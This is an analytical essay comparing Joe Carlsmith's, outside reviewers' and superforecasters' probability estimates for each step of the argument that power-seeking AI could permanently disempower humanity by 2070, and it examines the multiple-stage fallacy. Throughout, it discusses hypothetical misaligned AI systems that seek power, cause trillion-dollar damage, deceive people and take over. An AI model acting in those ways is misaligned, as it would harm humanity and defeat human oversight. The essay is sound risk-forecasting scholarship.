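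Extreme estimates can be interpreted in fewer ways. David Thorstad gave disempowerment 0.5%, so his *s* can be at most 0.5%. Trust in governments can't alone explain a number this low, because even a perfect response fails if the systems are strong enough. Thorstad has to be almost certain that AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage will lack either the ability or the desire to disempower humanity.

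Thorstad's review expressed scepticism about permanent disempowerment. He later objected that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it to that extreme, which suggests a reason for scepticism based on what agents want. Very few people, for example, want to rule the world. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

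This argument is more persuasive about AI systems in general than about the ones in the fifth premise, which have already sought power in ways that caused enormous harm. Some of those systems might still have limited aims, just as most bank robbers don't want to rule the world. But 0.5% is very low for a group that includes only systems that have done so much damage, and the 2026 paper doesn't try to defend it.

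At the other end, Daniel Kokotajlo gave 95%. In the reviews that Carlsmith collected, he doubted society's response and thought disempowerment very likely after a high-impact failure. In the model, 95% leaves at most a 5% chance that the systems are too weak or too modest in their aims to beat a disorganised world. If he thought there was a 20% chance that regaining control would depend on good organisation, he could give people at most a one-in-four chance of achieving it. Anyone who thinks a trillion-dollar failure could easily come from many small thefts by fairly limited systems should find 95% too high.

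The philosopher Ben Levinstein gave 50%. He wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, and to advantages humans might have besides intelligence. He also said people might hand power to AI systems voluntarily. If that happened, a better-organised response wouldn't help, since nobody would be trying to respond.

Many of the superforecasters were much more optimistic. In 2022, before they discussed the questions as a group, seven of the 21 put the probability of disempowerment at 1% or less. One of the seven gave 60% for a high-impact failure and 1% for disempowerment. The anonymous computer scientist among the outside reviewers gave similar estimates, with more than 80% for the failure and far less than 1% for disempowerment. Such numbers make sense if controlling the world permanently is much harder than damaging it. Criminals, terrorists and hostile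 states have done a great deal of damage, but none has come close to permanent control of the world.

Another superforecaster gave a 2% chance of a high-impact failure but a 50% chance of disempowerment if one occurred. This also makes sense, because an AI system might have to be very capable to cause a disaster that the forecaster considered so unlikely. The lower someone's estimate for the fourth premise, the more unusual the world they have to imagine when estimating the fifth.

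Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much. He suspected that much of the disagreement was about how to weigh the considerations, and said good forecasters might have their greatest advantage there. If so, their low estimates could be more reliable than their written arguments suggest. But their track records come mostly from questions with much nearer deadlines, and no one has a track record of predicting whether humanity can regain control from machines.

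### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that humanity's permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gives this a probability of 95%, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. Whether humanity's future would lose most of its value depends on what the AI systems would do with their power, which forecasters can try to predict, and on how good or bad that would be, which is a question of value.

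Carlsmith is sceptical of the view, held by some, that highly intelligent systems will end up with good values, perhaps by coming to see what is right. He argues that if programmers built an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent wouldn't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty. He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents might learn to cooperate because it benefits them, but thinks it unwise to depend on this when the AIs are much more powerful than humans.

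Aschenbrenner gave the premise 50%, for two reasons. He thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible aims and would probably win, so the systems that did take over would tend to be only slightly misaligned. Such a system might, for example, maximise GDP, properly understood, but neglect opera. He compared this to a victory for a political party one dislikes. He also thought an AI's values might be better than ours. Evolution is a crude process but produced human morality, and he saw no clear reason why training an AI couldn't do the same.

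The first argument depends on correction being easy. If people lose power mainly when they don't much mind losing it, the AI systems that take it will probably be mild. Carlsmith thinks that in most of these cases people would desperately want to stop the systems and be unable to, which removes the reason to expect mild ones. He also denies that an AI must be either mild or evil. On the Open Philanthropy form he wrote that he worries about systems using enormous power to pursue aims that have nothing to do with what humans care about, such as clicks on a website. As for evolution, he doubted that training a system to maximise clicks would give it anything like human morality.

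Aschenbrenner's 20% for disempowerment already excluded most of the mild cases, so his 50% must rest mainly on the second argument. Multiplying each man's probabilities for the last two premises gives a safer comparison, with 10% for Aschenbrenner and 38% for Carlsmith.

Others have doubts that better forecasting couldn't settle. Thorstad lists grounds on which a philosopher might deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic. Creating happy people may not make the world better, in which case their absence is no loss. Our descendants might have suffered. The beings that replaced us might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Thorstad himself gave the premise a probability of 98% in his review. The first two grounds also fit extinction better than disempowerment, since people who had lost power might go on living and having children under the control of machines.

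Christian Tarsney gave 80%, partly because he found it plausible that humans in these scenarios should have given the systems power but didn't. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may ultimately be right, especially if the systems are conscious, but he wants people to choose it deliberately, once they understand the stakes. Still, a good future would not be an existential catastrophe merely because nobody had chosen it. The main reason to choose deliberately is that people who hand over power carefully are more likely to get a good result than people who lose it by accident.

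Nine of the 21 superforecasters gave this premise 95% or more, eight gave it 20% or less, and only four fell in between. Six of the eight low answers came from the ten forecasters with AI expertise. People predicting the same events would not usually divide this sharply. Some may have expected benevolent machines, and some may have thought that only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the question as largely one of philosophy and ethics, and says he is less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it for that reason.

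Two readers who agree about everything that will happen before people lose power can still reach very different totals, depending on the probability they give the sixth premise. With Carlsmith's other five numbers, 98% gives a total of 5.3%, while 10% gives 0.5%. A forecaster can avoid this by stopping at the fifth premise and reporting the chance of permanent disempowerment, which is 5.4% on Carlsmith's numbers. Carlsmith considers that probability less ambiguous than the individual premises, and readers can decide for themselves how bad such a future would be.

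## How Carlsmith, the reviewers and the superforecasters weighted each step

Carlsmith's 5.4% probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is about ten times the figure implied by the superforecasters' median answers. With the last step included, whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, his total is about 25 times theirs. Yet the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three steps (timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty).

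The table shows Carlsmith's estimates from April 2021 alongside the median answers of the outside reviewers and of the superforecasters. A median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or halfway between the middle two if the number of answers is even. The last two columns compare the superforecasters with Carlsmith.

| Step | Carlsmith | Reviewers' median | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 | Superforecasters ÷ Carlsmith | Natural logarithm of that ratio |
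|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% | 1.23 | +0.21 |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | +0.12 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 58% | 1.45 | +0.37 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 25% | 0.38 | −0.96 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% | 0.13 | −2.08 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.04 | −3.20 |
| Total as stated | 5% | 2.75% | 1% | 0.20 | −1.61 |

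### Which steps make the gap

Because each total is a product, one can compare two totals by dividing them one step at a time. The superforecasters' 80% for timelines is 1.23 times Carlsmith's 65%. Together, their answers on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty would make their total twice his. Carlsmith's numbers are higher on the other three steps, by factors of 2.6 for high-impact failures, 8 for disempowerment and 2.4 for catastrophe, which together would make his total 49 times theirs. The superforecasters' greater pessimism about the early steps halves that ratio, so his total is about 25 times theirs.

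The whole gap therefore comes from the last three steps. Combining the superforecasters' first three numbers with Carlsmith's last three gives 10.3%, twice Carlsmith's own total. The reverse combination gives 0.1%.

Each step's share of the gap, measured in percentage points, depends on the order in which one changes the numbers. Starting from Carlsmith's estimate and changing disempowerment first, from 40% to 5%, lowers the total from 5.1% to 0.6%, a drop of 4.5 points. Changing disempowerment last, after replacing all the other numbers, lowers the total from 1.7% to 0.2%, a drop of 1.5 points. In both cases, the total falls to one-eighth of its previous value.

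Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. In the last column of the table, zero means the superforecasters agreed with Carlsmith, +0.69 would mean their number was double his, and −0.69 would mean it was half. The six entries add up to −3.20, the logarithm of the superforecasters' product divided by Carlsmith's. The three negative entries add up to −3.90, and disempowerment accounts for more than half of that.

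The entries for the two steps that seem technical, timelines and alignment difficulty, add up to +0.58, which raises the superforecasters' total relative to Carlsmith's by a factor of 1.8. The entries for the three that seem social, incentives, high-impact failures and disempowerment, add up to −2.92, which lowers it by a factor of about 18. The catastrophe step, largely a question of value, lowers it by a further factor of 2.4.

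The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the engineering and much less worried about what would follow. Their low estimates for failures and disempowerment could reflect either greater trust in people or doubt about how much the systems could do.

### How solid the reviewers' medians are

The reviewers' medians are less precise than they look, because not everyone answered every question and each median rests on between ten and twelve answers. Nate Soares merged several steps, so of his answers in the reviewers' spreadsheet, only the 85% for timelines fits the table. He also gave 95% for a step much like alignment difficulty, but without first assuming strong incentives. Including that answer would raise the median for alignment difficulty from 57.5% to 65%. David Wallace gave no number for catastrophe, and the anonymous computer scientist gave none for alignment difficulty.

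Two of the computer scientist's other answers are ambiguous. The timelines answer seems to be more than 99%, but if it means more than 0.99%, the median falls from 70% to 65%. The same reviewer put catastrophe at far less than 0.1%, possibly after misreading the premise. Without that answer, the median rises from 85% to 90%. Either way, the reviewers as a group were close to Carlsmith on most steps. They differed most on alignment difficulty, which they considered more likely than he did.

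The reviewers' medians for each step multiply to 8.9%, but the median of the totals they stated is only 2.75%. Suppose three forecasters each give 10% to a different one of three steps and 90% to the other two. The median for every step is 90%, and the medians multiply to 73%, but each forecaster's own total is only 8.1%. One low probability is enough to make a forecaster's total small, and taking the median at each step removes low probabilities that fall on different steps. The reviewers were also sceptical about different steps, so the step medians together don't describe a typical reviewer's view.

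The mean of the twelve totals is a third figure, about 17%, and Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland account for most of it. The phrase "the reviewers' estimate" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which figure it refers to.

The reviewers are not a representative sample of any profession either. Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy approached some of them because it expected them to have well-developed views that disagreed with his report in one direction or the other. It approached others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react, and some came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Learning what machine-learning researchers thought was not a priority. The wide spread of answers is partly a result of choosing some reviewers for their expected disagreement.

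The reviewers also read Carlsmith's numbers before choosing their own, which may have pulled their answers towards his. Four of the eleven who answered the question on incentives gave exactly his 80%. On Open Philanthropy's form, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he would "accept Joe's 40%" for alignment difficulty and his 65% for high-impact failures. The superforecasters were responding to the same report, but they still gave numbers far from his on the later steps.

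### Similar totals for different reasons

Five of the twelve reviewers gave a higher total than Carlsmith's 5%: Neel Nanda (9%), Ben Levinstein (12%), Lifland (30%), Kokotajlo (65%) and Soares (77%). The other seven gave lower totals: Christian Tarsney (3.5%), Wallace and the anonymous software engineer (2% each), Aschenbrenner (0.5%), Ben Garfinkel (0.4%), the computer scientist (less than 0.001%) and David Thorstad (0.00002%). Most of what the reviewers disagreed about is not visible in these totals.

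Aschenbrenner used Carlsmith's numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but his total was about a tenth as large. His lower probabilities for timelines (25%), disempowerment (20%) and catastrophe (50%) reduce the total by factors of 2.6, 2 and 1.9 respectively. Timelines account for more of the difference than any other step, although he wrote at length about correction. He estimated that his total would have been about 1.3% with Carlsmith's probability for timelines.

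Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner both gave 40% for alignment difficulty, but they meant different things by it. Aschenbrenner told Open Philanthropy that the vast majority of his 40% was for systems that are only subtly misaligned, not ones that would deceive people for twenty years. Carlsmith replied that he didn't regard subtle misalignment as the main kind to consider. Because Aschenbrenner was mostly picturing milder failures, he had reason to worry less about the later steps, which explains part of their disagreement about those steps.

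Lifland used Carlsmith's probabilities for timelines and catastrophe but raised the probabilities of the four steps between them, to 90% for incentives, 75% for alignment difficulty, 90% for high-impact failures and 80% for disempowerment. This made his overall estimate nearly six times Carlsmith's.

Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave timelines 10%, but thought that if the first three premises came true, people would have a 95% chance of failing to prevent a disaster and a 75% chance of failing to recover from it. The engineer gave both timelines and disempowerment 90%, but gave high-impact failures only 10% because of confidence in warnings.

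Wallace and the engineer should react very differently to news. If developers built an undisputed APS system tomorrow, so that the probability for timelines became 100%, Wallace's other answers would imply a total of about 17%, while the engineer's would imply 2.5%, barely more than before. But if people proved bad at responding to warnings and the engineer's 10% rose to Wallace's 95%, the engineer's total would go from 2% to about 22%. The totals don't show that Wallace was reassured mainly by the state of the technology and the engineer mainly by people's ability to learn from mistakes.

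Thorstad and Kokotajlo differ from Carlsmith in opposite directions, and their disagreements are spread differently across the steps. Thorstad's probabilities multiply to a total about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. His 0.1% for alignment difficulty makes the total 400 times smaller, and his 0.5% for disempowerment makes it another 80 times smaller. His lower estimates for incentives and high-impact failures reduce it by further factors of about 4 and 2, while he was slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines and catastrophe. Alignment difficulty, the step where he was most optimistic relative to Carlsmith, is mainly technical. He mainly asked Carlsmith for a stronger argument that agents with many different goals would seek power.

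Kokotajlo gave every step a higher probability than Carlsmith did, though none of his changes was nearly as large as Thorstad's. The largest was for disempowerment, where his 95% is 2.4 times Carlsmith's 40%. Together, the six changes raise the product to 44%, about 8.5 times Carlsmith's. Kokotajlo's stated total was higher, at 65%, because he suspected that multiplying many steps makes an estimate too low.

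Part of this contrast is arithmetic. A probability can't exceed 100%, so no estimate can be more than about 20 times Carlsmith's 5%, but an estimate can be any number of times smaller. On a logarithmic scale, Thorstad looks like a far more extreme dissenter than Kokotajlo, even though Thorstad is only 5 percentage points from Carlsmith and Kokotajlo is 60.

Soares's estimate has the fewest parts. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument, in which one step covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. He gave 85% to timelines, 95% to alignment difficulty and 95% to that final step, for a total of 77%. He wrote that most of the chance of survival in this estimate came from having more time than he expected. Carlsmith's corresponding numbers, for high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe, multiply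 to 25%, and the superforecasters' to 0.5%. Soares's probability of catastrophe, given that people have strong reasons to build APS systems and can't easily make them safe, is therefore 190 times the superforecasters'.

Soares forecast something slightly different from the others because he replaced Carlsmith's definition of APS systems with his own broader idea of AI systems worth worrying about. He expected the difference not to matter much. He also thought his 77% was probably too low.

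Garfinkel, whose answers implied 0.4%, said on his form for Open Philanthropy that he found it hard to tell which outcomes count as the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. He thought killing or imprisoning everyone clearly would count, but he wasn't sure about the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer emulations of human brains come to dominate the economy. Carlsmith replied that the answer depends on whether the emulations are human and how deliberate the change was. He said it would be an edge case if the emulations took over through a series of voluntary trades but most people, on reflection, would not have wanted that outcome.

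Forecasters who expect the same future can still give different probabilities for the last two steps, disempowerment and catastrophe, if they define disempowerment differently. A forecaster who counts a gradual and fairly pleasant handover as disempowerment will tend to give that step a higher probability, and catastrophe a lower one, than one who counts only violent takeovers.

### The superforecasters' two rounds

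The superforecasters went through a longer process than the reviewers to reach their final numbers. In September 2022 Good Judgment collected answers from the original 21 superforecasters, who had each worked alone. Ten of them were classed as experts in AI. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could work as a team, question one another's views and update their answers. Other superforecasters added their own judgements at this stage. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round of updates, and the table shows the medians of everyone's most recent forecasts at that time.

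The medians for the first three steps, which are conditions for a disaster, all rose between the two rounds, from 67.5% to 80% for timelines, from 85% to 90% for incentives, and from 50% to 58% for alignment difficulty. The medians for the last three steps, which cover the disaster itself, all fell, from 30% to 25% for high-impact failures, from 13.5% to 5% for disempowerment, and from 76.5% to 40% for catastrophe.

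The group could have moved because members changed their minds, because the new members were more optimistic about the later steps, or both. It is hard to know how much each contributed, because the final medians include people who were not in the first round and the public spreadsheet lists individual answers only from 2022.

The change in the catastrophe median is the hardest to interpret. Few answers were near the 2022 median of 76.5%, which fell between the very high answers and the very low ones, so a few changed answers or new members could move it a long way. The final median of 40% may also be a number that hardly anyone believed. The disempowerment median is more stable, but it also depends on small choices. The 13.5% figure leaves out a forecaster who wrote "Less than .5%" instead of a number, and counting that answer lowers the median to 12%.

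The superforecasters' 2022 medians multiply to 0.9%, about a sixth of Carlsmith's total. In that round, too, they were at least slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three steps and more optimistic about each of the last three. The disempowerment step accounted for the largest part of the gap in both rounds.

Discussion did not bring the group's medians closer to Carlsmith's on the steps that mattered most. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later had people concerned about AI risk debate sceptics, and its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved substantially towards the other.

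### AI experts and other superforecasters

The superforecasters with AI expertise thought high-impact failures were less likely than the other superforecasters did. In 2022 their median for that step, which requires a trillion dollars of damage, was 13.5%, against 40% for the others. Yet they thought alignment was more likely to be difficult, with a median of 65% against 40%.

The two groups gave similar medians for disempowerment after such damage, 13.5% among the experts and 10% among the others. Multiplying each group's medians for the first five steps gives about 0.8% for both. But the experts' median for catastrophe was 20%, while the others' was 95%, so the final products are 0.16% and 0.75%. On these figures, AI expertise made almost no difference to forecasters' estimated chance that people lose control for good, but it made a large difference to their estimates for individual steps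 and to how bad they thought the result would be.

The comparison is weak evidence because the groups are small and their members disagreed very widely. The experts' answers on high-impact failures ranged from 0.001% to 80%. Their median is halfway between one person's 7% and another's 20%, and one different answer could have moved it to either number.

### Totals that don't match the steps

The survey asked for the overall probability of a catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true. That should equal the product of the six answers, and for about a dozen of the 21 superforecasters it does, apart from rounding. Others gave totals that are inconsistent with their answers for the individual steps.

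One AI expert gave an overall probability of 15%, but this person's steps multiply to about 0.4%. The total can't be higher than any single step, and the same expert gave only 10% for catastrophe. Another expert stated a total of 5%, about 700 times the roughly 0.007% that the steps imply. One forecaster without AI expertise made a smaller error in the other direction, stating 12% when the steps imply 16%. Another gave a total of "20% or around 0%", while the steps multiply to 0.0002%.

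Both experts gave a total equal to their own answer for disempowerment. They may have answered that question as if it asked for the overall chance of disempowerment, not the chance given that the earlier steps had happened. If so, multiplying their answers counts the earlier doubts twice and makes the result much too low. This is a guess, and two experts' totals don't establish what the whole group meant. But the mistake would matter most for the late steps, which is where the superforecasters differ from Carlsmith.

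Between 2022 and May 2023, the product of the superforecasters' medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median of the totals they stated rose from 0.3% to 1%. A product of medians can differ from the median of the products, as it does for the reviewers, so the superforecasters need not have been inconsistent. Carlsmith's 5% is about 25 times the product of their medians but only five times the total they stated.

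The superforecasters also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their final median estimates were a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI existed by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, which is more than twice their stated total for the six premises and about eleven times the product of their medians for those premises.

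The later deadline could explain the difference, since the AGI question allows 130 more years for something to go wrong. But if both sets of questions concern roughly the same kind of disaster, more than 90% of the danger would have to come after 2070 to fit the 0.2% figure. With the stated total of 1%, the share would be a little under 60%, which is easier to believe. The AGI question is also broader, because it covers any loss of control, not only cases that meet all six premises.

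The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070, twice their 40% for AGI. These answers are compatible because an APS system has to outperform the best humans only at some important tasks. Carlsmith has questioned, however, whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap. If AGI would count as an APS system, the forecasters' answers imply that about half of the scenarios with APS systems in 2070 would have no AGI. Many forecasters may therefore have had fairly limited machines in mind when they answered the later questions. If so, their 5% for disempowerment could reflect the weakness of those machines as much as confidence that people would regain control.

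## Whether multiplying the steps distorts the total

The superforecasters' final stated total was higher than the product of their median answers, and Daniel Kokotajlo's total was higher than the product of his answers. If multiplied totals tend to be too low, either the probabilities people give for the steps are too low or the steps leave out some of the danger.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

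In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had got through the first four. Silver's numbers for the last two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

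The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Silver's forecast as his main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which describes three mistakes that make multiplied totals too low. When people judge a later stage, they fail to assume that the earlier ones happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen the list, and he advises against this style of reasoning altogether.

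Yudkowsky blames Silver's error mostly on the first mistake. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured a candidate who had just won months of contests. The markets' 74% corresponds to roughly 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky points out how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market to back them up.

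His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that all his probabilities were conditional, as he had stated in a footnote. He had looked for other routes to revival and found only very unlikely ones. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before calculating the total how high it would have to be for him to sign up. But he granted that it is hard to imagine several surprising things having happened, and that an early version of his model had too many categories for "other" failures, which added up to 75%.

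Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that two bad examples can't show that it usually fails and that businesses use it successfully to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. That is fair, but a business can check each step against thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected to the name because it leaves unclear whether the fallacy is using stages at all or making one of the three mistakes. The distinction matters for Carlsmith's estimate because each mistake would need a different correction.

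### What an earlier step reveals about a later one

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the world's institutions will handle AI competently. If they do, misaligned systems have a 40% chance of causing a major failure, and people then have a 10% chance of failing to correct it. If they don't, those chances are 90% and 70%.

| Institutions | Major failure | No correction after a failure | Both |
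|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Incompetent | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 40% | 33.5% |

The averages for the two steps multiply to 26%, but the true probability of both is 33.5%. Suppose there are 200 such worlds, half of them with competent institutions. Major failures happen in 40 of the worlds with competent institutions and 90 of the others. People fail to correct 4 of the first group and 63 of the second, which makes 67 uncorrected failures out of 130, or about 52%. The forecaster should use 52% for the second step rather than the 40% average, because a major failure is evidence that institutions are incompetent, and incompetent institutions are also worse at correction.

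The averages of 65% and 40% are Carlsmith's numbers for high-impact failures and disempowerment. If his 40% were an average of this kind, replacing it with 52% would raise his total from 5.1% to 6.6%. But he meant it as a conditional probability, and his reasons for it include how badly things must have gone by that point. His number therefore needs correcting, if at all, only for what he failed to take into account when he imagined the failure. Carlsmith lists such omissions among the possible biases of his method.

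The distortion grows when more steps share a cause. An earlier step could be whether anyone releases an unsafe system, with a probability of 20% under competent institutions and 80% under incompetent ones. With this step added, the three averages multiply to 13%, while the true figure is 25.6%, about twice as high. Almost all the social steps could share a cause like this, since the same governments and companies make the decisions at each one.

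But a failure can change institutions as well as reveal how competent they are. Suppose the shock makes half of the incompetent worlds competent before they respond. The probability of failing to correct then falls to 31%, and multiplying the original averages makes the total too high. Conditioning properly can therefore raise or lower an estimate. Someone who expects a major failure to frighten people into reform has a reason to think disempowerment less likely after one than before it.

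Soares makes a related argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The future usually surprises people, so if the first few steps on a list come true in order, whoever wrote it probably understood something important, and the later steps deserve more confidence. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested fast AI progress and "general civilizational incompetence" as causes that could link the steps. He doubted that everything was linked, because how hard alignment turns out to be doesn't seem to depend on how well governments respond. But even if neither affects the other, Yudkowsky proving right about the engineering would be a reason to take his pessimism about society more seriously.

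The same problem affects models of survival. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne propose a model in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that, because of how the layers are related, someone with no view about any of them should think destruction more probable than it might first seem.

### Reluctance to give extreme probabilities

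Splitting a step shouldn't change the total. If a forecaster gives a step 95% and then divides it into two equally likely parts, both of which must hold, each part needs about 97.5%. Many people feel uncomfortable giving a number that high to a claim about the future. If they give each part 90% instead, the step falls to 81% without any new argument.

Six probabilities of 95% multiply to 74%, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% on any step can't get a total higher than 26%. Soares describes the extreme case, in which people try to look reasonably uncertain and give every step about 50%. The total for *n* steps is then 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures, and Soares worries that the number of steps largely produced it.

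Carlsmith's answers don't fit this pattern very well. His 80% for incentives and 95% for catastrophe are well above 50%, and he gave reasons for each. He also tried a shorter, three-step version, giving 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment being difficult, and 20% to misaligned systems then disempowering people on a catastrophic scale. These multiply to 4.6%. If he had been giving middling answers out of habit, fewer steps should have produced a higher total.

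The shorter total is slightly too low to be consistent with the longer one. Every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the three-step total should be at least 5.1%, and the last step would need to be about 23% instead of 20%. The difference is well within Carlsmith's rounding. But the exercise isn't an independent test, because he already had the longer version in mind. He says he tried to keep his numbers consistent, and doubts that rewording the argument does much to remove the bias.

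He also wrote positive versions, which ask whether things will go well. He wanted to counter the feeling that it is more responsible to be sceptical and so give a low probability to whatever claim one is asked about. In the six-step positive version, however, each probability is 100% minus the original one, so the resulting 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe is equivalent to the original estimate.

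Carlsmith's better defence of splitting an estimate into steps is that some outcomes require many things to happen. In his replies to Soares, he gives the example of somebody winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Anyone who estimated the probability of this in a single step might overlook how much has to happen. Merging steps can therefore hide unlikely conditions, although splitting them can exaggerate doubt. Carlsmith thinks the argument about AI contains at least three separate claims: that people will build such systems, that aligning them is a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it in time. Reasonable people can doubt any one of these claims without doubting the others.

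Soares used Carlsmith's three-step version for his own estimate of 77%. He guessed that six steps would give him a lower total, then tested this with off-the-cuff probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His total fell by eight percentage points when he added three steps, even though he was watching for the bias. Still, two forecasters with those totals would hardly count as disagreeing.

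### Routes that skip a step

Carlsmith allows only a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises. He told Soares that he didn't think these routes came close to half of the danger, because nearly every scenario of a power-seeking catastrophe includes great damage and human disempowerment. The two premises least necessary to such a scenario are strong incentives and difficult alignment.

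His own numbers give a rough size for each route. If weak incentives leave a 15% chance that the alignment premise is true, as his shorter version implies, the route through weak incentives has a probability of

0.65 × 0.20 × 0.15 × (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.0048,

or about half a percentage point. This assumes that the last three steps are as likely as they are when incentives are strong, so it is probably a little high.

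The other route could add much more. Carlsmith gives a 31% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that safe ones won't be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. He mentions the possibility that "alignment is easy but we mess up anyway". A company in a hurry might skip a cheap safety method, or a government might use an old, unsafe system it had stolen. Each percentage point of catastrophe risk within that 31% adds about 0.3 points to the total. A 5% risk adds 1.6 points, which is most of Carlsmith's allowance, and a 10% risk adds 3.1.

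This omission matters especially for the social steps, because when alignment is easy, almost all the remaining danger comes from what people do. A forecaster who expects thirty developers, some much more cautious than others, shouldn't assume that a safe method will protect everyone as soon as it exists, and has good reason to add more than one or two points.

### How many things have to go right

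Soares thinks Carlsmith has split the wrong outcome into steps. In Carlsmith's positively framed versions of the estimate, humanity survives if any one of several things goes well, so a forecaster who gives each of six things a 50% chance of going well ends up with a 98% chance of survival. Soares thinks survival requires several things to go right together. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and are good at solving it. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. He stresses that these are not his actual estimates.

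Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that the key question is whether humanity really needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving when at least one of the three is missing, its overall chance rises to 61%. The same two objections apply to Soares's example as to Carlsmith's six premises, since it leaves out other routes and its middling numbers multiply to a small total.

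A forecaster can use the two approaches to check each other. The chances of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%, so Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe and Soares's illustrative 22.5% chance of survival can't both be right. A person who finds both sets of steps plausible learns that some of the numbers must be wrong, which they wouldn't have noticed from either set alone.

Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in his review. He noted that experienced board game players often aim for a win condition, a position from which they are confident of winning before the game ends, and he thought people should ask how likely humanity is to reach such a position with AI. One possibility would be for the leading developers to agree to slow down, use safer AI systems to stop anyone building dangerous ones, and do extensive alignment research in the meantime. He suspected that people who think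 only about avoiding a disaster underestimate its probability, partly because they underestimate the problem of many actors.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future was too broad for his report. It would have to cover the misuse of aligned AI, disappointing futures without any obvious disaster, and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that some of this was out of scope, but said one can ask which situations are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are ideal.

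Lifland's narrower question is useful for the social steps. People might stop one rogue system after another until 2070 without making the next attempt any less likely. Under Carlsmith's premises, that would count as a success because of their deadline, although the danger would be no smaller in 2071. To answer a question about stable positions, a forecaster has to say what would end the danger, such as an enforceable agreement or a safe method that everyone wants to use, but must still estimate how likely each of these is.

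### Multiplied totals and direct estimates

One way to look for a bias is to compare a person's multiplied total with the total they give when they use fewer steps or none. Ben Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the number of steps might have pushed his answer down, even if the argument does require many things to happen. Carlsmith said he was sympathetic to this concern.

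Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a significantly different total from a direct estimate, and in which direction. Judging by their numbers, it seems to have done so for some of them. Matching totals are weak evidence against a bias, because multiplying is the easiest way to produce a total and forecasters may have reached their direct estimates that way. In most of the large mismatches, the multiplied total was lower than the direct estimate, as Yudkowsky would predict.

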